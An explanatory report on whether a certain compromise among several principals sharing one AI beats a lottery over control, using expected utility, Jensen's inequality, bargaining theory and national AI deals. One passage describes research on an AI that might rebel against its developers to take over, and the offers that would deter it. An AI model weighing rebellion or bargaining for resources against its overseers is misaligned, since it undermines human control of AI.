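# Compromise or Lottery: When a Certain Compromise over a Shared AI Is Better for Every Party

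## Several principals, one AI, and two ways to settle who is served

A shared AI is a single AI system that acts for several parties, called its principals. These may be people, groups, companies or states, and the system is there to serve their aims. Sharing an AI is no harder than owning one alone unless the principals disagree. If they do, they need a rule that settles whose aims the AI pursues and how far. The more the AI can do, the more this rule matters.

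This report compares two rules for deciding whom a shared AI serves. Under a *lottery over control*, the principals hold one random draw and the winner gets full control of the AI. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. Under a *compromise*, the principals agree in advance, without any draw, on a policy that partly serves each of them. The question is when some compromise is better than the lottery for every principal, judged by that principal's own aims.

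The word "principal" comes from the study of delegation. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, defines a principal as an entity on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. Although the protocol gives each principal a separate agent, one of its observations also applies to a single shared AI. A lone principal can resolve any conflict in its own instructions, but several principals have nobody above them to decide, so they must agree among themselves or have agreed beforehand on an arbiter or a policy.

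Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to jointly deploy one extremely powerful AI. The paper also describes a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands. A closely related paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), adds examples in which a team jointly controls office software and several companies or nations share a security system.

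The arrangements that governments and companies made in 2026 only partly resemble the two-nation case. In October the Canadian government committed up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars to an equity stake in Cohere, an AI developer founded in Toronto, alongside the chipmaker NVIDIA, the telecoms company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what Canada wants in return, including at least 1,000 technical jobs, 1.7 billion dollars of computing infrastructure in the country by 2030, and a Canadian headquarters. Schwarz, as a retailer, has no obvious reason to care about any of these. Six weeks earlier Cohere had reached terms with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the combined company would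 have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, so each country would have one. In Britain the developer Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a national frontier model (one among the most capable of its time), according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). A phone company, a bank and an arms maker may well want different things from that model.

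Many states rely on an AI that somebody else controls. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the restriction. These countries shared the AI only in a limited sense, because one state could end access for all the others.

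*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a treaty under which nine founding countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Alignment targets, which fix what the AI aims at, would need a two-thirds majority of votes plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block any target but could not impose one alone. A voting rule of this kind is a procedure for choosing a policy, not itself a lottery or a compromise. The policy that wins the vote might serve all nine countries or only the ones that voted for it.

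### The draw and the deal

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives an example with numbers for both options. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to control the first AGI, and each side has an even chance of winning. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. On a scale from 0 to 100, each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

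If the two sides talk, the welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some copies of everything for the sake of diversity, and add some robots and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that both sides would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 percent of the value of complete victory for certain, instead of an expected 50 percent.

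The figure of 60 is a stipulation, and the arithmetic doesn't show that two such movements could find a deal this good. But the example does clarify what "better for every party" has to mean. Before anyone knows who wins, the deal is worth more than the race to both sides, so economists call it better *ex ante*. *Ex post*, after the result is known, the deal is better only for the loser, because the winner has 100 and would have lost 40 by taking it. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every principal and better for at least one. Tomasik's deal Pareto-dominates the race ex ante but not ex post. No compromise could do so ex post if the winner of the draw gets everything it wants, because nothing is better for the winner than that. The claim that compromise is better for everyone therefore applies only before the draw.

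Tomasik's lottery is the outcome of a race, whereas principals who share an AI could hold the draw deliberately. Critch gives an exact description of how. Before its first action the AI generates a random number and stores it. With probability *p* it then follows policy A for good, and otherwise it follows policy B for good. It never switches between them afterwards. A lottery over control is the special case in which A is the best policy for the first principal and B the best for the second. For each principal,

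value of the draw = *p* × (value of A) + (1 − *p*) × (value of B).

Here both principals use the same *p*, which is reasonable for a public draw whose odds everyone can check. Principals may still disagree about what A and B would lead to, and much of Critch's paper deals with such disagreements.

### What the numbers measure

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gives the usual account of what a number like 60 measures. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries less, and coconuts least. The banana is assigned a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. The strawberry's utility is the probability *s* at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise.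 If the person is indifferent at even odds, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If the person would give up the strawberry for even a slim chance of a banana, the strawberry's utility is close to 0.

When utilities are found in this way, the utility of any gamble equals the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. This sum is the gamble's *expected utility*. According to the theory, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

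If a deep ecologist rates Tomasik's deal at 60 out of 100, the ecologist is indifferent between the deal and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of total victory and a 40 percent chance of total defeat, and therefore prefers the deal to a gamble with a 50 percent chance of victory. The difficulty is whether a deal exists that both sides would rate that highly. The usual reason for thinking so is that extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.

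Money makes the simplest illustration. Suppose that a person's utility from *x* dollars is the square root of *x*, and that the person can have either $50 for sure or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. On average the flip also pays $50. The utilities differ:

$50 for sure: √50 ≈ 7.07

coin flip: ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The person takes the $50, because staking it on the flip could raise their utility by only 2.93 but could lower it by 7.07. The first $25 raises utility from 0 to 5, and it takes another $75 to raise it from 5 to 10. Utility that rises by less with each further unit is called *concave*, or is said to have "diminishing returns".

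The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is $25, since √25 = 5. This person would trade the coin flip for $26 but not for $24. A person whose utility rises in proportion to money has a certainty equivalent of $50 and is indifferent between the flip and a sure $50. If utility rises faster than money, the certainty equivalent is above $50, and the person prefers the flip to a sure $50.

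The square-root person prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip with the same average entirely because of the curve of their utility function. Economists call this person risk-averse, a term that can mislead by suggesting a dislike of chance itself. A second coin flip, which pays $81 or $1, illustrates the difference. Its utilities are 9 and 1, which average 5, so the person finds it exactly as good as the first flip, and both exactly as good as $25 in hand. The person is indifferent among the three even though the payoffs are $100 apart in the first flip and $80 apart in the second, while the $25 is certain.

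An agent could also object to chance beyond this. Such an agent would violate independence, one of the theory's axioms. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it, if one prospect is better than another, then mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better. Some philosophers and economists reject the axiom. The argument for compromise does not depend on their being right, because it is about principals who maximize expected utility and have diminishing returns to whatever the AI can provide, such as computing time, land, money or influence.

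Because the endpoints and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, each principal's utilities can run from 0, for the worst relevant outcome, to 1, for full control of the AI. A chance *p* of control, with the worst outcome otherwise, is then worth exactly *p*. On such a scale, the coin flip above is worth 0.5 and the sure $50 about 0.71. This scaling does not compare one principal's welfare with another's. If two principals each get 0.6 from a deal, the deal is as good for each of them as a 60 percent chance of control, but one may care enormously about the result and the other hardly at all.

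When two principals want opposite things, the loser of the lottery gets 0. With three or more principals, a loser may get more than 0, because the winner may partly share the loser's aims. An equal lottery among three principals is then worth more than a third to some of them, and a compromise has to beat that higher value.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Both the draw and the deal require the principals to agree, and each principal will ask what it can expect without an agreement. That expectation is the principal's *fallback*, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point.

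For Critch, the fallback is separate machines that compete with each other. At home this could mean "domestic disputes between domestic robots". Between states it could mean an arms race that leaves each nation less time to ensure its own system is safe. Forethought describes a case where the fallbacks are unequal. If the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and little share in the benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". The American fallback is to go ahead alone, which gives the United States a much stronger bargaining position. Tomasik concludes more generally that what a side can demand in a compromise depends on its chance of winning if it kept fighting, so compromises reflect the balance of power even if people feel that each side should have an equal say.

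A compromise can therefore be better for a principal than a coin toss but worse than an open race. Suppose that one of two principals would win the race nine times in ten, and that racing uses up no resources. A compromise worth 0.6 to that principal is better than a fair coin toss, which is worth 0.5, but worse than the race, which is worth 0.9. The weaker principal would prefer either the toss or the compromise to the race, which is worth only 0.1 to it. Real races do use up resources, often a great many, and that lowers what both principals can expect if they refuse.

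There are four main views about what principals in this position should do. The first is that compromise is better for all of them. Tomasik holds a version of this view, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives compromise a large role in the long run, arguing that the most likely way to a very good future is some kind of trade or compromise between people whose moral views partly converge. The second is that a lottery is sometimes better for everyone. Tomasik accepts that this is possible for agents with increasing returns, but thinks such agents are rare. An example is an agent who values a happy brain by the square of its size, and so would prefer an even chance at all the matter there is to a guarantee of half. The third view comes from followers of the economist John Harsanyi, who would have the AI maximize a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with fixed weights. They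 would accept either a compromise or one principal's complete victory, whichever gives the higher total. The fourth comes from students of war and bargaining, such as the political scientist James Fearon, who start from the assumption that the real alternative to agreement is conflict, which has costs that a fair lottery would not.

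## The case for compromise: a guaranteed share beats a chance at everything

The view that compromise is better for all the principals is based on a short proof. The proof replaces each principal's chance of winning the draw with a guaranteed share of the same size, so a 30 percent chance of controlling everything becomes certain control of 30 percent. Any principal with diminishing returns from control prefers the guaranteed share.

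### The proof

Suppose that a shared AI controls a fixed stock of resources, *R*. Under the lottery, principal *i* gets all of *R* with probability *p*ᵢ and otherwise gets nothing. Exactly one principal wins, so the probabilities add up to 1. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility that principal *i* gets from *x* units of resources, the lottery is worth this much to that principal:

*p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*R*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(0)

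Instead of holding a draw, the principals can divide *R* so that principal *i* gets the share *p*ᵢ × *R*. The shares add up to *R* because the probabilities add up to 1, so there is exactly enough for everyone. Each principal then gets for certain the amount that the lottery would give them on average.

Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about concave functions, settles which is better. It states that the utility of an average amount is at least as high as the average of the utilities:

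*u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ × *R*) ≥ *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*R*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(0)

The left side is the value of the share and the right side is the value of the lottery. The left side is strictly higher if the utility function is strictly concave, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, and the principal could either win or lose the lottery. If this holds for every principal, the division is strictly better than the lottery for all of them.

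A graph of a principal's utility shows why the theorem holds. If a straight line connects the two ends of the curve, at 0 and at *R*, the value of the lottery lies on that line, and a 30 percent chance of winning puts it three-tenths of the way along. The value of the guaranteed share lies on the curve at the same horizontal position. A concave curve bulges above the line, so the share is worth more than the lottery.

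In a simple example, three principals have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent of winning full control of a stock of 100 units. Each has square-root utility, scaled so that full control is worth 1. The lottery is then worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to them, while guaranteed shares of 50, 30 and 20 units are worth 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. The principal with the worst odds more than doubles its expected utility, and the one with the best odds gains about 40 percent.

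*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) applies the same reasoning to power. It argues that most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. The average is one life either way. The example is persuasive partly because most people value control of their own life far more than control of a stranger's, but that is still a case of steeply diminishing returns. Since nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, or when or where, the paper concludes that most actors would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains.

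The proof still works if the loser of the draw gets something. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, gives an example in which two agents with square-root utility face two equally likely states of the world. In one state the first agent has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 7.5. If they agree to pool everything and split it evenly, each gets 62.5 units in both states, for a utility of 7.91. A compromise can replace any lottery over ways of dividing *R* by giving each principal its average share, since the averages always add up to *R*.

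The principals also do not need to know how large *R* will be, because they can agree on percentages. Whatever the size of the stock, each principal prefers a guaranteed percentage of it to an equal percentage chance of getting all of it, so it still prefers the guaranteed percentage when it is unsure of the size. This assumes that the odds of winning do not depend on the stock's size.

### How little curvature is enough

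Concave utility guarantees the result but isn't required for it. A principal prefers the compromise exactly when its utility at its guaranteed share lies above the straight line from *u*ᵢ(0) to *u*ᵢ(*R*), regardless of the curve's shape elsewhere.

Suppose a principal wants to run a research programme whose equipment costs 10 of the 100 units and is useless without more money to run it. The principal's utility is 0 up to 10 units and the square root of (*x* − 10)/90 after that. This function isn't concave, because it is flat at first and then climbs steeply. Yet 50 guaranteed units are worth 0.67 to this principal, compared with 0.5 for an even chance of all 100. A guaranteed percentage of the units equal to the odds of winning them all is better at any odds between about 11 percent and certainty. At lower odds, the share would cover little or nothing beyond the equipment, if it covered that,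 and the principal would do better to gamble.

The principals don't all have to be risk-averse either. If each principal always prefers more resources to less, it prefers any sure amount above its certainty equivalent to the lottery. So a division that everyone strictly prefers to the lottery exists exactly when the certainty equivalents add up to less than *R*.

Suppose that two principals each have a 50% chance of controlling all 100 units of resources. One has square-root utility and a certainty equivalent of 25. The other is risk-neutral, meaning that its utility is proportional to resources, and has a certainty equivalent of 50. These add up to 75, leaving 25 units for them to share. An even split would give the whole benefit to the risk-averse principal, since the risk-neutral one is indifferent between 50 units and the lottery. But if the risk-averse principal takes 40 and the risk-neutral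 one takes 60, both are better off than under the lottery. Insurance companies make money in the same way. A householder will pay more than the average loss from fire to avoid the risk, and a company that insures thousands of houses is nearly indifferent to it.

A risk-averse principal can sometimes make a deal even with one who likes risk. Suppose the other principal's utility rises with the square of its resources, as it does for Tomasik's imagined admirer of large happy brains. Its certainty equivalent is then about 70.7 units. Together with the risk-averse principal's 25, that makes 95.7, which is less than the 100 available, so a split of 27 to 73 is better for both than the coin toss. Two principals who liked risk this much would need about 141 units between them, so no split could satisfy both.

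Moorhouse describes an insurance deal for parties who are unsure how much there will be to share. Annie and Bob will each get half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie is risk-neutral, and Bob's utility is the logarithm of his resources. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's expected share rises from 55 to 66 units. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but he now gets 70 or 18 instead of 100 or 10. He is better off because his certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount he would value as much as the gamble, rises from 31.6 to 35.5. This gain is separate from the one in the proof. Principals could get both by first replacing the lottery with fixed percentages and then trading risk about the total.

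How much a party must be offered to agree depends heavily on how fast its utility levels off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers an AI that might rebel against its developers and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, the developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from trying. The paper also considers an AI whose utility from *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never goes above 1 and reaches 0.98 at $394. An offer of about $394 is enough for this AI, even if it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that the developers will pay. Few principals who share an AI would settle for so little, but one side's strong risk aversion is enough to make a deal possible, whatever the other side is like.

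### Ten thousand units and a race

Moorhouse's main example has much larger stakes. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that would let one of them take almost everything. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both have logarithmic utility (to base 10), so each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to utility. This gives the winner a utility of 4 and the loser a utility of 0.

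value of the race = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

A utility of 2 corresponds to 100 units, so 100 is the certainty equivalent for each country. If they share the future evenly, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Each would accept anything over 100, so 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left after both get their minimum. Moorhouse calls this the surplus and calculates how it shrinks as the odds become lopsided. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with square-root utility.

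| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus, log utility | Surplus as share of total | Share with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% | 17.6% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% | 1.9% |

Some surplus remains however lopsided the odds, as long as neither side is certain to win, but the odds affect which deals both sides would accept. With logarithmic utility, both countries prefer an even split to the race as long as the favourite's chance of winning is below about 92 percent. With square-root utility, that threshold falls to 70 percent. Both would accept a split in proportion to the odds in every row of the table, as the proof implies. At odds of 99 to 1, this split would give the United States 9,900 units,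 more than its minimum of 9,120, and China 100 units, more than its minimum of about 1.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the 98 percent figure, which depends on the assumed utility function. With square-root utility and even odds, the certainty equivalent is about 2,550 units instead of 100, so a guaranteed 5,000 is about twice what each side needs to accept a compromise, rather than fifty times. With utility proportional to resources, the certainty equivalent is 5,000.5, so an even split falls half a unit short and neither side gains from it.

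Under logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is also very sensitive to what the loser keeps. At even odds, it is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. If the loser keeps 100 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalent rises from 100 to 1,000. If the loser keeps a hundredth of a unit, it falls to 10. If the loser keeps nothing, its utility is minus infinity, and neither side would accept any risk of losing. Square-root utility behaves more sensibly here, since letting the loser keep 100 units instead of 1 raises the certainty equivalent only from 2,550 to 3,025. The gain from a deal is large under either curve but much larger under the logarithm, and it is hard to say which curve is closer to how a government values resources on this scale.

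The surplus also shows how much a compromise could waste and still be worthwhile. Dividing control of an AI may mean duplicated work, inspectors and slow decisions. At even odds, the two countries would still prefer an even split to the race if this waste used up almost half of the resources under square-root utility, or almost 98 percent under logarithmic utility. At odds of 99 to 1 with square-root utility, even a 2 percent loss would rule out a deal.

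### When the total grows a thousandfold

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, made a related argument about growth in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and restated it in an article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Normally, when two sides divide resources, one side's gain is the other's loss. Advanced AI could expand the total so much that both sides would gain hugely from any reasonable division, and taking most of it would add little by comparison.

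Drexler draws this as a set of curves, but a numerical example is more exact. Two parties each start with half of the present total, and both have logarithmic utility (using natural logarithms this time).

| Growth of the total | Gain from ending with 50% | Gain from ending with 90% | Change for the party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| by half | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| a thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | +5.30 |

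If the total grows by half, a party that takes 90 percent instead of half more than doubles its gain and leaves the other party much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90 percent adds less than 10 percent to the gain, and even the party with the small share ends up with 200 times what it had. Drexler adds that a party that tries to take everything provokes a conflict it might lose, and he argues that this risk gives the attempt a negative expected value.

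The comparison only works if the parties judge from where they stand today. In both rows of the table, the step from 50 to 90 percent is worth 0.59. Growth leaves that value unchanged but makes it look small next to everything else the parties stand to gain. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges in its notes that, by the logarithmic formula, going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Most people would want the first raise far more, but they are judging from an ordinary income. The article therefore requires that the parties face, in effect, one decision that spans the whole expansion. In a long series of small decisions, they would compare shares from a new and richer starting point each time, and grabbing could look as tempting as it does now.

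The argument also depends on what a party gets if it tries to take 90 percent and fails. Suppose it keeps only what it has today. If the total will grow by half, trying for 90 percent is better than accepting 50 percent when the chance of success is above 41 percent. If the total will grow a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92 percent. But if a party that fails still gets 10 percent of the enlarged total, the required chance is 73 percent in both cases. So growth strengthens the case for compromise only to the extent that fighting puts the growth at risk or that the loser is shut out of it. A lottery over control shuts the loser out unless the winner is generous.

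Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small shares. They calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5 percent of it would pay everyone on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year. In an extreme case, it might hardly matter whether a very rich state gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its income to the rest of the world, as long as it gave something. Any principal whose aims a small share would satisfy therefore has a strong reason to reject a lottery over control, which would usually leave it with nothing. However, *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, mentions that the returns to extra resources could diminish more slowly in future, for example if resources can buy people more time and not just more entertainment that they have no time for.

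### The same proof inside one person's head

Philosophers have reached the same result by asking what people should do when they are torn between moral theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent confidence in a theory under which global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and 40 percent in a theory that favours charities for future generations. It seems natural for her to split her donations 60 to 40.

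Lloyd assumes that neither theory is "risk loving", meaning that, according to each theory, giving a sum for certain to a charity it approves of is no worse than a lottery that gives the same sum on average. Each theory therefore ranks the 60–40 split at least as high as a draw that gives the health theory a 60 percent chance of deciding where all the money goes and the future-generations theory a 40 percent chance. The argument is the same as in the earlier proof, with theories in place of principals and degrees of confidence in place of odds.

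Lloyd's condition doesn't involve expected utility, and the proof doesn't need it either. Any principal that finds a sure amount at least as good as a gamble with the same average will accept the division, even if it dislikes chance itself or gives extra weight to the worst outcome. Either attitude violates expected utility theory, but in a way that favours compromise.

When resources come in indivisible units, Lloyd proposes a separate draw for each unit. The more units there are, the closer the overall result comes to a proportional split. Two principals with square-root utility and even odds each have an expected utility of 0.5 from a single draw for everything, 0.60 from two draws for half of the stock each, and 0.67 from four draws for a quarter each. A guaranteed half gives each of them 0.71. Principals who can't divide their resources finely can therefore still get most of the benefit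 by holding several small lotteries.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, make the proportional split a starting point for negotiation. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's money and may spend it freely. The representatives sign a contract only if all of them prefer it to spending their shares separately. The paper also describes cases where splitting is impossible or foolish. Someone deciding whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley cannot split the choice. In another case, called Procreation, a donor is equally torn between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. On the paper's scale, this split scores 0 under both theories, and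 so does an even lottery between the two charities. Giving everything to a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria scores 3 under both.

In another case, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can block either shaft and save the animals in it, or leave both open and save some of each. If the rescuer divides the bricks between the shafts, debris washes in and all the animals die. On Peter Singer's view, which counts all the animals equally, saving the giraffes is worth 10, saving the canaries is worth 20 and leaving both shafts open is worth 16. On Shelly Kagan's view, which counts a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe, the same options are worth 10, 5 and 8. Dividing the bricks is worth 0 on both views, so a literal split is far worse than a lottery here. But an even lottery between the two shafts is worth 15 on Singer's view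 and 7.5 on Kagan's, so leaving both open is a compromise that is better than the lottery on both views. A rule of dividing everything in proportion would never lead the rescuer to that compromise.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that at least one compromise is better than the lottery, but it doesn't establish which one to choose. In Moorhouse's example at even odds, each country would accept any share from 1 to 99 percent, so both would accept a 2 to 98 split over the lottery, just as they would an even split.

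Choosing among these splits takes a further principle. Kaczmarek and his co-authors use John Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks and picks the option with the highest product. If one contract gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the products are 16 and 12, so Nash's rule favours the equal gains. The rule has a drawback when the fallback is a lottery. Lloyd gives the example of a theory with a 60 percent chance of control and square-root utility, which would accept 36 percent of the money for certain because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. Against a risk-neutral rival, a version of Nash's rule that weights the theories by confidence gives it only about half of the money, a tenth of the total less than it would get if it were risk-neutral too. Lloyd sees no reason why the right split should depend on a theory's attitude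 to risk. Principals who share an AI could make the same complaint, since those who most fear losing the draw would give up the most to avoid it.

The proof also doesn't show that the principals should divide the resources at all. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Moorhouse's forum post introducing the paper, OscarD argued for a single superintelligence that the United States and China would build together, with each having some influence over its values. OscarD preferred this to "dividing up the universe into two camps", because one agent can trade off different values more easily than two rivals can, and rivals may threaten or fight each other. A joint AI could be better for both countries than a partition that already beats the lottery.

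For the proportional division to be better than the lottery for everyone, the following conditions have to hold. Several of them leave some slack.

1. The principals can divide the resources in any proportion, or come close to it with many small draws.
2. The total is about as large when the principals divide it as when one of them controls everything. Losses are tolerable if they are smaller than the surplus.
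3. Each principal finds its guaranteed share at least as good as the lottery, and at least one finds it strictly better. Diminishing returns ensure this. If some principals prefer the gamble, a different division may still work, provided that the certainty equivalents add up to less than the total.
4. Nobody puts a special value on having everything. A principal that does may rate 99 percent of the resources far below 100 percent, and then even a large share can be worth less to it than a chance of total control.
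5. Each principal cares only about its own share. The proof gives no guarantee to a principal that is badly harmed by what the others do with theirs, or that mainly wants to have more than they do.
6. The principals agree on the odds. If each is too optimistic about its own chances, their demands can add up to more than there is.
7. The lottery is what the principals would otherwise face. A principal with a better fallback will compare the compromise with that instead.
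8. The principals expect one another to keep the agreement. They don't have to be certain of it: with square-root utility and even odds, a promised half is better than the draw if the chance of receiving it is above 71 percent, even if a broken promise leaves the principal with nothing.

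## Compromises that combine aims: the utility possibility frontier

Many of a shared AI's decisions require a single choice for everyone rather than the division of a resource. An AI that runs an office building has to set one temperature for each room, and an AI that advises an alliance has to recommend one plan. In these cases the principals choose among whole policies, and they have to compare a policy with the lottery by the utility each principal gets, not by amounts of a resource.

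With two principals, the comparison can be shown on a graph where each policy the AI could follow is a point, with the first principal's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If their aims are opposed, so that each values its own full control at 1 and the other's at 0, then full control for the first principal is the point (1, 0) and full control for the second is (0, 1). A lottery that gives the first principal a chance *p* of control, and otherwise gives control to the second, is the point (*p*, 1 − *p*). As *p* goes from 0 to 1, these points trace the straight line between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, draw the same graph for a person unsure between two moral theories, and call the lottery's place on it the "random dictator point".

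The *utility possibility frontier* is the set of points from which neither principal can gain unless the other loses. If it bulges above the straight line, some compromises are better for both principals than the lottery. One way to get a bulge is to divide resources between principals with diminishing returns. With square-root utility, for example, an even split gives the point (0.71, 0.71). Some other ways work even for principals whose returns don't diminish.

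For any number of principals, let *d*ⱼ be what principal *j* would do with full control, and *p*ⱼ its chance of getting it. An outcome *x* Pareto-dominates the lottery if

*u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ × *u*ᵢ(*d*ⱼ)

for every principal *i*, with a strict inequality for at least one. The right side is what principal *i* can expect from the draw, including whatever it gets when somebody else wins.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) contains a voting problem that is a good exercise for the test. Each of three factions has a favourite option that the other two dislike. The first two factions like option A almost as much as their favourites, and option B slightly less than A. The third faction dislikes A but likes B almost as much as its own favourite. In the table, the factions are assumed to make up 55, 25 and 20 percent of the group,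 with odds in the draw that match their sizes and utilities for A and B that fit this description.

| Outcome | Faction 1 (55%) | Faction 2 (25%) | Faction 3 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over control | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A for certain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% chance of A, 20% chance of faction 3's favourite | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| B for certain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Option A fails the test because the third faction would lose its 20 percent chance and get nothing in return. If that faction keeps its chance and the other two combine theirs to support A, the resulting draw passes, since two factions gain and the third is no worse off. Option B is better for everyone than either draw.

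### A different compromise for different odds

When two principals have opposed aims, an outcome worth *a* to the first and *b* to the second is at least as good as the lottery for both if the first principal's chance of winning is between 1 − *b* and *a*. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a third option is worth 0.7 to each side, so both prefer it to the lottery when the first principal's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 percent. A principal with more than a 70 percent chance would prefer the lottery.

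No single outcome beats every lottery, unless it gives both principals everything they want. A principal with a 99 percent chance of winning gives up almost nothing by gambling, so it will only accept an outcome worth at least 0.99 to it. But if the frontier lies above the line everywhere between the two corners, then for any odds strictly between 0 and 1 there is a compromise that both principals prefer to the lottery, though which compromise it is depends on the odds.

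By this test, the deal between Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, worth 60 out of 100 to each side, is better than the race for both as long as each has more than a 40 percent chance of winning. For other odds, Tomasik suggests a formula for the frontier:

ecologists' utility = 100 − (welfarists' utility)² / 100

If the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can get 64, so the deal of 60 each is just inside the frontier. If the welfarists have only a 20 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists, who would refuse the deal of 60 each. But a compromise that leaves the welfarists at 20 gives the ecologists 96. In general, if the welfarists' chance is *p* and the compromise leaves them as well off as the race would, the ecologists gain 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) points. They gain 25 points at even odds, 16 at odds of four to one and only about 1 at odds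 of 99 to one.

Tomasik offers the formula only as an illustration, and nobody has measured how much real ecologists and welfarists would value such a deal. The more general claim is that a frontier bulges like this whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites, for reasons that have little to do with risk.

### Giving way on what the other side values most

In the ecologists' case, the frontier bulges because the two sides rank the animals differently. This would happen even if each animal had a fixed value to the ecologists, regardless of how many others remained. The welfarists would offer to start with the insects, because the ecologists would lose the least value there for each unit of suffering prevented. With each further step, the ecologists would lose more per unit, so the frontier curves.

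Tomasik has another example in which two sides compete for the universe. Both are risk-neutral, so their utility rises linearly with resources. One side wants to make paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon. The other wants to run simulations of happy minds and needs stars for their energy. Suppose that planets provide 80 percent of the value the paperclip makers could get from the universe and stars provide the other 20 percent, with the proportions reversed for the other side. A coin toss for control is worth 50 out of 100 to each side, and so is an even split of both planets and stars. If the paperclip makers take all the planets and the other side takes all the stars, each gets 80.

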